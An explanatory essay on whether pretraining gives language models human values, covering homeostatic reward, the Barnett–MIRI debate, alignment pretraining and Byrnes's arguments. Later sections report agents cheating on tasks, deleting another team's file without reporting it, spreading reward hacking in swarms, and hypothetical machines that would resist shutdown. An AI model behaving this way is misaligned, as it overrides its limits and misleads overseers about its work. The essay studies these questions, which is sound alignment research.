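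Researchers could use Anthropic's methods to extract emotion vectors from a model before and after robot training, and check whether the model came to represent "falling" or "overheating" as more unpleasant. They could then steer the model with those vectors and see whether the robot became more cautious. If nothing changed, learning to move would have added skills without changing the model's picture of good and bad.

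Robots have some internal senses, such as sensors for the angles of their joints. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals such as hunger and temperature are different in kind, because an organism has to keep them within a narrow range to stay alive. An unusual joint angle usually does not harm a robot arm.

### Reward that depends on need

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to explain where reward comes from. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature, each of which has an ideal value, or set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

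D = (Σ |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, and n and m are constants. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose a snack provides 2 units of energy. For an animal that is 10 units short, the snack lowers the drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. For one that is 4 units short, the reward is 12. For an animal already at its set point, the snack overshoots and the reward is −4. If the animal that is 4 units short of energy is also 10 units short of water, the reward drops from 12 to about 1.2. The formula thus makes food more rewarding to a hungry animal and less rewarding to a very thirsty one.

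Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this kind of reward also stays as close as it can to its set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than 1, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent can't change D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping the later drives low. Without the discount, the total would depend only on the drive at the start and at the end. An agent could then come close to starving in between at no cost.

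An agent of this kind also learns to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to warm up when the cue came, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response. Learning linked the cue to an inborn need, much as in Byrnes's account of how people come to fear the mere mention of a spider.

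The rewards that language models receive in post-training don't depend on need in this way. A good answer gets a high score regardless of how many good answers the model has already given.

### Machines that can come to harm

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines needs of their own. According to USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), the machine would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Good actions would stabilize the variables, and undesirable ones would upset them. Damasio argues that an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

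Described this way, "health" might be just another name for a reward that developers control. If a cruel answer lowers a number and has no other effect, the machine has only a score at stake. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, set a higher standard. They call a body vulnerable if its condition affects the agent's ability to look after it, so that decline makes further decline harder to prevent. In one of their simulations, an agent that runs too low on energy can't move and depends on its partner to feed it.

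Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that vulnerability could also lead to care for others. Their argument is theoretical and goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so the world can damage it. Unless it works to prevent this, it drifts towards a state in which it can no longer act.
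2. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it should keep many options open. The standard measure of this is empowerment, the agent's capacity to influence what happens next.
3. Other agents can create or destroy options, so it often pays to keep them in good condition.
4. An agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It may come to treat others who reliably coordinate with it as part of itself, and look after them accordingly.

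In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that an agent's actions can produce. An agent that can produce eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because every action leads to the same outcome.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may gain options by restricting others, but think this often backfires in the long run. Still, an agent that helps others because they keep its options open has little reason to help anyone who can't. Care for the elderly is one of the uses the researchers have in mind, and a frail patient can do little to keep a robot's options open. Treating reliable partners as part of oneself doesn't solve this, because the agent would then have more reason to include a wheelchair than a toddler, who is less reliable.

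### Knowing that a partner is hungry

Yoshida and Man tested whether agents with needs help each other. In their simplest simulation, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, only one of two agents, the Possessor, has access to food. At each step, the Possessor either eats the food or passes it to the other agent, the Partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

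The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One responded only to its own drive. Another could also see the Partner's energy level. In a third, the Partner's drive affected the Possessor's own:

D = D of the Possessor + 0.5 × D of the Partner

The last version had both this coupling and the ability to see the Partner's energy. Possessors without the coupling rarely shared food, even when they could see that the Partner's energy was low. Those with the coupling kept both agents supplied. The ones that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often as a safeguard, while the ones that could learned to pass it when the Partner needed it.

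When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food exposes the Possessor to a 10 percent chance of losing about 2.9, an expected loss of 0.29. It also reduces the Partner's drive by 2.9. If the coupling has weight w, that reduction is worth 2.9 × w to the Possessor, so sharing gives the Possessor a net gain at that step whenever w is more than 0.1, and never does without coupling.

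The result is therefore nearly built into the reward, so it is weak evidence about how sympathy evolved. It is still a clear example of an agent that has perfect information about another's need and no motive to act on it, like the neighbor who hears the baby and goes back to sleep. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier paper on the same task, concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

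That seems to contradict Christov-Moore and colleagues, but the simulation isn't a fair test of their argument, which requires an agent that loses something when the simulation ends. The simulation ends for both agents if either one's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. A well-fed Possessor loses nothing when this happens, because an agent already at its set point earns no further reward by staying there.

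### Evidence and drives

These studies support the view that sensors add evidence about what triggers feelings, but that a drive requires something else. Sensors inside the body wouldn't supply a drive either. Developers could train a model on heart rates, hormone levels and recordings from the hypothalamus of thousands of people, along with everything those people saw and wrote. The model would have much better evidence about the mechanisms behind drives than text provides, and it might learn rules that no textbook contains. But training would still reward it only for accurate prediction, including predicting when someone's blood sugar would fall.

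However, a drive doesn't have to come from a regulated variable. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, plays to win because its training rewarded winning, and winning has no set point. Approval Reward may not have a set point either, since people can enjoy admiration without having been short of it. Regulation alone also isn't enough to add a drive. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature but doesn't learn from the errors it corrects.

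A signal works like an innate drive only if it rewards or punishes a system that learns from it. A set point makes the reward depend on what the system currently needs. This dependence is an important feature of hunger and thirst, but perhaps not of every human drive.

### The machine's own needs

A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its processor cool would have needs, but they would differ from human needs, and like Byrnes's squirrels it would get good at whatever served them. A system that had read all of human literature and had a drive to stay charged would have a motive to use what it knew about people to get electricity. It would also have a motive to avoid being switched off, and Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that empowerment includes a drive for self-preservation. A need for electricity seems unlikely to lead to tenderness towards infants or shame in front of a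 friend.

Yoshida and Man's simulations support this objection, because the agents' own needs didn't make them generous. The researchers had to write the Partner's drive into their reward. Developers could try to do the same with people's needs, but the machine would then have to detect those needs. In another experiment, the agents had to infer a partner's energy from an outward expression of five numbers. Each agent learned to read its own expressions and applied the same reading to its partner. This works only if both agents express their states in the same way, but a robot with a low battery doesn't look or sound like a hungry person. Pretraining might be more useful here than a body, since models already predict people's reported feelings about as well as a stranger can.

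Developers could also try to copy human needs directly. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models simulated energy, temperature and pain, and testing whether the models would stop to rest or look for food when this conflicted with a task. That might imitate hunger fairly well, but it wouldn't produce the social drives, because nobody knows the formula for those.

Even a machine whose reward depended directly on people's bodily needs could misjudge what they value. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, someone fasting for religious reasons has a strong drive to eat by late afternoon. A machine whose reward included half of that drive would keep offering food. To learn why it should stop, the machine would need information about what the fast means to the person, which is the kind of thing people explain in words.

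## Whether knowledge of values turns into action on them

Pretraining gives models a good deal of knowledge about what people value, but whether that knowledge influences the models' behavior is a separate question. A machine could understand why someone is fasting and still keep offering them food. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long argument about this by claiming that GPT-4 had made real progress on a problem that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be hard.

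### The argument over GPT-4

The colleagues were Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that aligning AI will be very difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's stories about the difficulty, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further away from it. The machine that grants the wish throws her out. The wish didn't mention that she should survive or be spared terrible burns. GPT-4 rarely makes this kind of mistake, because it usually does what people mean.

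Barnett's claim concerned a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, which falls between understanding human values and caring about them. He accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. A machine that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave answers that Barnett thought were nearly as good as an average person's. He expected that developers would soon be able to use such answers to define another system's goal.

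Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values causes trouble later, when developers try to make those values the machine's goals, because they have poor control over that process and complex goals are harder to instill than simple ones. Bensinger asked for a concrete way in which a better grasp of language would help.

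Another reply was that a very short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks such a program would make AI safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That is an advantage, but the rest of the system still has to act on the model's advice.

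Soares objected, on different grounds, that GPT-4 may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire, but answering such questions doesn't specify what a very powerful system should pursue. Such a system would search through outcomes nobody has considered, including some that look good and aren't, and small errors in its picture of people could grow into large ones. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could identify what is worth pursuing nearly as well as ordinary people.

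### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter thought Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. GPT-4 knew human values in that sense, but so does anyone picked at random. MIRI meant what people would endorse on ideal reflection, if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Working that out would take new moral ideas and arguments, which the commenter thought would be about as hard to produce as scientific discoveries. The commenter also wasn't sure the second meaning was coherent.

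A model trained only on books from before 1800 would learn that most writers thought women should have no part in government. It would be right about human values in Barnett's sense. The books would also contain some evidence of what those writers might have concluded on reflection, such as Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 case for women's rights. But pretraining would reward the model for predicting how often people accepted her arguments, not for working out whether they should have.

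Barnett replied that a system with a limited task needs much less than a full account of what is good. To cure cancer without killing the patients, it needs only ordinary judgment about side effects. This is a good reply for limited systems, which Yudkowsky himself had recommended building first, but it doesn't help with a system that has to decide what the future should look like.

Neither meaning settles whether a model acts on what it knows. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any. In 2023 there was little evidence either way, but several experiments have since examined what pretraining contributes to a model's judgments and to its choices.

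### Moral judgments without human labels

If Barnett is right, it should be possible to get good moral judgments out of a base model without first teaching it which answers are correct. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried this with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that fit together:

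1. It gives random labels, "true" or "false", to a few claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."
2. It proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one.
3. It scores the whole set by how well the base model can predict each label from all the others, and subtracts points for contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
4. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

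The resulting labels agreed with people's on at least 81 percent of 2,024 everyday moral judgments for every model. The smallest Llama model did little better than chance when asked for its judgments directly. The algorithm also did better than the chatbot versions of the same models, and about as well as training on human labels. In a second test, it raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on comparing how pleasant two experiences are.

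The algorithm settled on labels that pointed in the right direction, even though the same labels with every answer reversed would have predicted each other just as well. Vision models trained only on images needed human ratings to show which side of a distinction people prefer. A base model has learned how people use the words "polite" and "true", and that seems to be enough to orient the labels correctly. Memorization may also have helped, because both sets of questions were public before the models were trained.

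Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the rights of people from 213 social groups. The base models failed in 11.97 percent of cases and the chatbots in 9.85 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the algorithm. Failures were rarer for statements that a group *should have* a right than for statements that the group *has* it. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned people's aspirations. The difference also means that some failures may be accurate descriptions of an unjust world.

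These results are good support for Barnett, because they show that people can extract readable moral verdicts from base models without human labels. But the models only labeled statements, and someone could do that correctly without acting on the values involved.

### Reward models that inherit preferences

During post-training, a reward model predicts people's judgments. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, so its preferences may come from the human judgments, the original language model, or both.

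Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier work had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same human judgments. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

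The new study found the same pattern across 54 questions. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations and reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the Gemma-based models don't just favor words like "love" whatever the question. The differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, and may have more to do with word frequency than with values.

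Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama assign to these words. When they trained new reward models on identical data, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then leveled off. With about 100,000 pairs of compared outputs, it mostly disappeared, but a similar gap between Qwen, a Chinese model family, and the other two did not. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs.

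The mathematics of reinforcement learning from human ratings helps to explain why a base model's leanings persist. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. The best possible result under this penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose one model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "freedom" over "love", and another with odds of 1 to 4. If the reward multiplies the odds by 8, they become 32 to 1 and 2 to 1. Choosing between these two words, the first model now says "freedom" 97 percent of the time and the second 67 percent, although both received the same reward. A developer who also builds the reward model from the same base model counts its leaning twice.

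This is solid evidence that pretraining gives a model preferences of some kind, and that they can persist through later training. The preferences are narrow, though, since a model that ranks the word "freedom" highly may not respect anyone's freedom. The study also can't show which text caused the difference between Llama and Gemma.

### Honesty about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested something closer to conduct. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to say something like "not amazing". A psychological model of politeness explains such answers by giving each possible remark a score:

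score = a × information + b × kindness + c × appearing to have the right balance of the two

The higher the score, the more likely the speaker is to choose the remark. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights a, b and c from language models' answers at regular points during post-training. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of feedback and two training methods.

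Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout, whichever feedback it received. Feedback designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information, and feedback that emphasized harmlessness raised the weight on kindness, but the feedback didn't make the two models converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, which suggests that training for longer on the same feedback wouldn't have closed the gap.

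Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because both starting models had already gone through their developers' own post-training, which might be the source of Qwen's bluntness. The models also answered multiple-choice questions, some of which asked what another speaker would say, so the weights partly reflect the models' predictions about people.

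### Pretraining on stories about AI

The most direct test is to change the pretraining text and keep everything else as similar as possible. This is expensive, so researchers have mostly done it with small models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

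They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

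| Pretraining text | Scenarios similar to the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so the 51 percent is not a sign of a strong tendency to misbehave. The bad stories also had no effect on the other scenarios. The evidence that good stories help is much stronger. They may have worked partly like an answer key on the first set of scenarios, which had an average of about 2,800 documents each, but the improvement was just as large on scenarios that had no documents.

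All four models were trained on a huge amount of human writing about honesty, loyalty and betrayal, so there is little reason to think that the ones that chose badly had learned much less about these things. A small amount of text about how AI systems behave reduced the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. How a model acts when it plays an AI apparently depends heavily on what it has learned about AI and isn't determined by what it has learned about people.

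The model trained on text with little discussion of AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps, with few examples of AI to imitate, it imitated decent people more. If so, ordinary human writing gives a model some inclination to behave well, and stories about treacherous machines weaken that inclination. But the model may have chosen the good options simply because they sounded more like what people approve of.

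These differences partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behavior that a model represents clearly. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training mostly targeted other risks, such as helping users do harm, so it was not a hard test of whether the differences persist.

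Timing made only a small difference. Without that instruction, the post-trained model that had been trained on good stories throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model that got them only in the last 1 percent of its base training. Developers can add this disposition late and with little training, so it doesn't depend on the model having absorbed it from trillions of words.

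### How often models cheat

Models trained on large amounts of human text also differ widely in how they behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when they work as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

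The tests consist of 25 scenarios, each run several times. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The spread shows that pretraining on human text does not by itself make a model follow rules. Any of these models could presumably explain why deleting a colleague's work is wrong. Differences in pretraining data may still contribute to the spread in cheating. Developers choose different sources, filter them differently and add different synthetic text, and Tice and colleagues found that 1 percent of the data can make a large difference. The models also differ in size and in post-training, where a reward for passing tests can teach a model to pass them dishonestly.

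Other tests found much smaller differences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect cheating. That is plausible, but AISI compared finished models, so it could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training either.

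AISI also found clear examples of models failing to act on values they knew. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it. In other cases the models may not have understood the rules, since they often described what they had done as allowed.

Stating the rules explicitly makes misunderstanding less likely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time when the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, and 8.5 percent of the time when it listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often when instructed not to.

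A teammate's example can affect an agent's behavior even more than instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Thirty-three percent of agents cheated when they had no earlier work to look at, compared with 94 percent when they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted.

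In both studies, the researchers changed the situation but not the models, so neither pretraining nor post-training can explain the difference. A model's cheating rate therefore depends partly on the test. Gray Swan's ranking may well reflect real differences between models, but a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs on that test could cheat much more often when its teammates cheat and get away with it.

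Cheating is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has picked up human values. People cheat too, so a model that had learned exactly how people behave would sometimes cheat. Another model might avoid cheating only because post-training punished it for getting caught. Byrnes's robot, which learns to want its owner to notice it following rules, would also score well on this measure.

### Dispositions that come with a role

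Pretraining gives a model dispositions, but most of them depend on the role it is playing and the situation it is in. A base model has learned how both honest and fraudulent accountants continue an email. It has also learned what AI systems are supposed to be like. The prompt and post-training largely determine which of these patterns the model follows, although pretraining affects how readily it follows each one. Some leanings, such as Gemma's towards relationships, appear across many questions and may depend less on a role.

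Yudkowsky's distinction between what a machine predicts and what it prefers is less sharp for language models than he suggested, because a base model acts by predicting what comes next. If it learns to predict that an AI assistant would refuse to deceive its developers, it will usually refuse when it plays the assistant. When Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in their models' training data, the models' choices changed too. Steering experiments, such as those with Claude's "desperate" vector, also show that a representation can influence a model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

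Knowing people's values doesn't make a model act on them. To measure how much pretraining and post-training each contribute to whether it does, researchers could take several base models with known differences in their pretraining text, give each one several kinds of post-training, and observe all the resulting agents in long tasks that reward cheating. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text and Murthy and colleagues varied the feedback, but neither group observed agents at work.

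One commenter on Barnett's post thought that current models already care about people's preferences to some extent, and that MIRI's real concern was whether powerful models would care robustly. Robust care would have to persist in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to get results. Vaid's agents lost most of their honesty under much weaker pressure, after seeing one teammate's cheat accepted.

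## What follows for copying human values into a machine

Suppose a company invents a pill that ends grief overnight, and a man whose wife died last week asks an AI assistant to order it for him. Nobody has written about living with such a pill, so the assistant can't look up what people think of it. Its response will depend on whether its developers copied people's verdicts, their reactions, or the drives that generate both.

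### Verdicts, reactions or drives

An assistant that copies verdicts does whatever people would call right. Text contains nearly everything needed for this, and base models already make everyday moral judgments that mostly agree with people's. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* describes the hope that nobody will have to define human values, because a pretrained model's messy version of them "may be sufficient as is".

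To judge the pill, the assistant would have to extrapolate from what people say about antidepressants, drinking to forget and the duty to mourn. These verdicts conflict, and its answer might depend on whether the pill's advertising calls it a medicine. The copy also keeps the opinions in its training text unless developers collect new verdicts. If they do, it follows public opinion wherever that goes, even if most people have taken the pill and no longer see any point in mourning.

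An assistant that copies reactions predicts what the man will feel and do. It needs records of conduct as well as text, because people write little about ordinary behavior, and it needs information about this particular man. It might predict that he will be relieved for a week and then ashamed of not missing her. Such a prediction probably carries over to new situations better than a verdict does, because people have written about many circumstances in which they felt ashamed of forgetting the dead. The prediction fails if the pill changes what produces his reactions, for instance by weakening his attachment to his children as well. Developers would then need new data from people who had taken it. Predicting reactions, which casinos also do, doesn't settle which ones to bring about.

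To copy the innate drives, developers would write rules like the ones behind them into the reward function that trains a machine. More text wouldn't help much, because the missing information is about how the drives work. That information may be fairly short. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. A machine with such drives would have its own reaction to the widower's pain, so it could respond to the pill without any precedent. But it would keep changing as it learned. People with much the same drives have fought on opposite sides of most wars, so developers couldn't be sure in which direction the machine would change.

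### Decency by imitation

Today's assistants get most of their verdicts and reactions from pretraining. Byrnes thinks this is why they are fairly decent, although he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he starts from the fact that a system acting at random would never achieve anything difficult. He thinks only two alternatives work in practice. A system can have a goal and search for actions that achieve it, as a chess program does. Or it can do what a skilled person would do in the same situation, which he calls imitative learning.

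Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitative learning, and that nothing in people works the same way. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the queue only if they want some, or perhaps if they want to be like Ahmed. A base model needs no such motive. If it has learned to expect the word "sorry" at a certain point in a letter, it writes "sorry" there. Human desires and habits shaped the letters it learned from, so they "come along for the ride", as Byrnes puts it. Most people who write something kind aren't preparing to betray the reader, so on this view a model that writes something kind usually isn't either.

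Byrnes uses made-up figures for finding a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. A network with random parameters finds the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, training on ratings to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30 percent. Measured in doublings of the probability, pretraining contributes log₂(0.001 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 out of about 164, or 95 percent. Reinforcement learning contributes only about 5, but a change of the same size could also raise a model's chance of lying from 1 percent to 30 percent. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly all of a model's ability while a short later stage greatly changes how the model behaves.

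This is roughly what Byrnes fears. Training on ratings removes rude and incoherent behavior, but raters can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end once betrayal became advantageous. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, and he expects it to favor the second kind. He bases this on general arguments and on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. Some current agents rarely cheat in tests, which suggests that the damage can be small. However, an agent that behaved well only under observation would also pass those tests.

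Several readers objected that people aren't decent enough to be worth imitating, given how they have treated those in their power. Byrnes replied with the case of Alice, a retired hospice nurse trapped by a blizzard with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know what she does, yet he expects more than 90 percent of people in her place to comfort the daughter. One reader answered that parental love is a special case and that many people neglect their aging parents. Both points seem right, and a machine that imitated people would copy both kinds of behavior.

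### Copying a person and copying how a person changes

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems lack it, since a language model ordinarily remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. People do learn continually, and this changes what they care about as well as what they know.

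In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a model can imitate a person at one moment much better than it can imitate the process by which that person changes. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its parameters over a million rounds. A second network learns to predict the program's moves. Once developers freeze the second network's parameters, it can play the way the program played. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes using only its temporary activations.

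Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between well enough to learn a subject nobody has invented yet. The model would mostly learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about the subject, even from a thousand students' diaries.

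Readers replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, so it doesn't have to do all its learning within a single pass through the network. Byrnes thinks notes help only a reader who can understand them. A person who had never studied linear algebra would need weeks with a textbook before she could understand it, and her brain would change during those weeks. Another reader pointed out that a series of models does learn from experience, because developers use the failures of each version to train the next. This fairly describes how assistants have improved, but people still decide what the models learn.

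Changing one's values may be easier to imitate than inventing a field of mathematics. Someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse already had all the concepts involved, and the visit changed how much they mattered. Text also records such changes unusually well, in conversion stories, memoirs, decades of letters and arguments in which one side gives way. An imitator might learn from these how people revise their values, even if Byrnes is right about mathematics. But it would learn a tidied version, since a memoirist who explains why he left his church may not mention that his new friends were all atheists. Some moral changes also depended on new ideas, such as the idea that everyone has rights simply by being human.

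Researchers could test this by giving a base model the first ten years of an unpublished diary and asking it to predict which of the writer's convictions will change. If the model had learned how people revise their values, it should do better than one given only the last of those entries, and better than a guess based on how opinion shifted generally.

### Whether long learning dilutes the inheritance

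Even a perfect copy of a decent person could change a great deal over time. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To match what humanity has achieved since 30,000 BC, they would have to invent whole sciences with no new data from outside. He argues that they would need to keep updating their parameters, and that they would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so the selection would have to depend on how well ideas worked, judged against some objective. Over the centuries, the influence of pretraining would fade.

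Byrnes doubts that language models could do this. He expects them either to stay close to human knowledge and remain fairly decent, or to go far beyond it and lose their decency. When a reader mentioned a new system for mathematics as a sign that models could teach themselves, he replied that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs. Such advances weaken the case for his doubts about what language models can discover, but they fit his point about selection. A proof checker selects for correct mathematics, not for honesty or kindness, and nobody has a checker for those traits.

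A simple formula shows what the dispute depends on. Let x be the share of a model's conduct that reflects its human-like starting point. Suppose each round of training replaces a fraction a of that conduct, and a share c of the training material supports the original values. Then

new x = (1 − a) × x + a × c.

If a is 1 percent and none of the material supports the original values, x falls from 100 percent to 37 percent after 100 rounds and to less than 1 percent after 500, which is the dilution Byrnes predicts.

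Character training rewards a model for behaving like a particular good character. One reader proposed continuing it for as long as the model learns. If it made up a tenth of the training material, x would settle at about 10 percent instead of zero. But what survived would depend on what developers continued to reward, and hardly at all on pretraining.

The same reader suggested that existing values can guide learning. People interpret new experiences through what they already care about, and often end up caring about it more. For example, a manager who hits every target but notices that her staff are miserable may decide not to repeat the method. If a model's existing values determined what it learned in this way, c would depend on x. If c equaled x, nothing would be lost. If the selection were slightly unfaithful, so that c was 98 percent of x, then x would still be about 90 percent after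 500 rounds but only 14 percent after 10,000. Values can't really be divided into percentages like this, and a model that had lost a tenth of its honesty might lie in just the cases where lying was most useful to it. Still, the formula suggests that guidance by existing values could preserve decency for a long time, but not indefinitely.

Other readers thought that reinforcement learning on a human-like base might produce agents that pursue goals very effectively but keep human goals. People show that this combination is possible. Byrnes agrees, but he attributes it to innate social drives, which keep rewarding a person for decency throughout life, whereas pretraining happens once. The human example therefore doesn't show that the combination would last in a machine without those drives.

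Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from a random starting point and still got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. Developers who use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining haven't yet run either test, because pretraining may still determine most of what the model does.

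### Writing social drives into the reward function

If decency needs constant renewal, developers could try to supply it the way evolution did. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has built a machine that learns like a human brain and asks him what to write in the space for its reward function. He would start with versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward:

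1. The machine watches a great many videos of people and forms concepts of their emotions. Programmers find these concepts inside it and label them.
2. Detectors for faces and voices register when it is paying attention to a person.
3. The reward function then rewards it when that person seems happy and, in conversation, when that person seems pleased with it.

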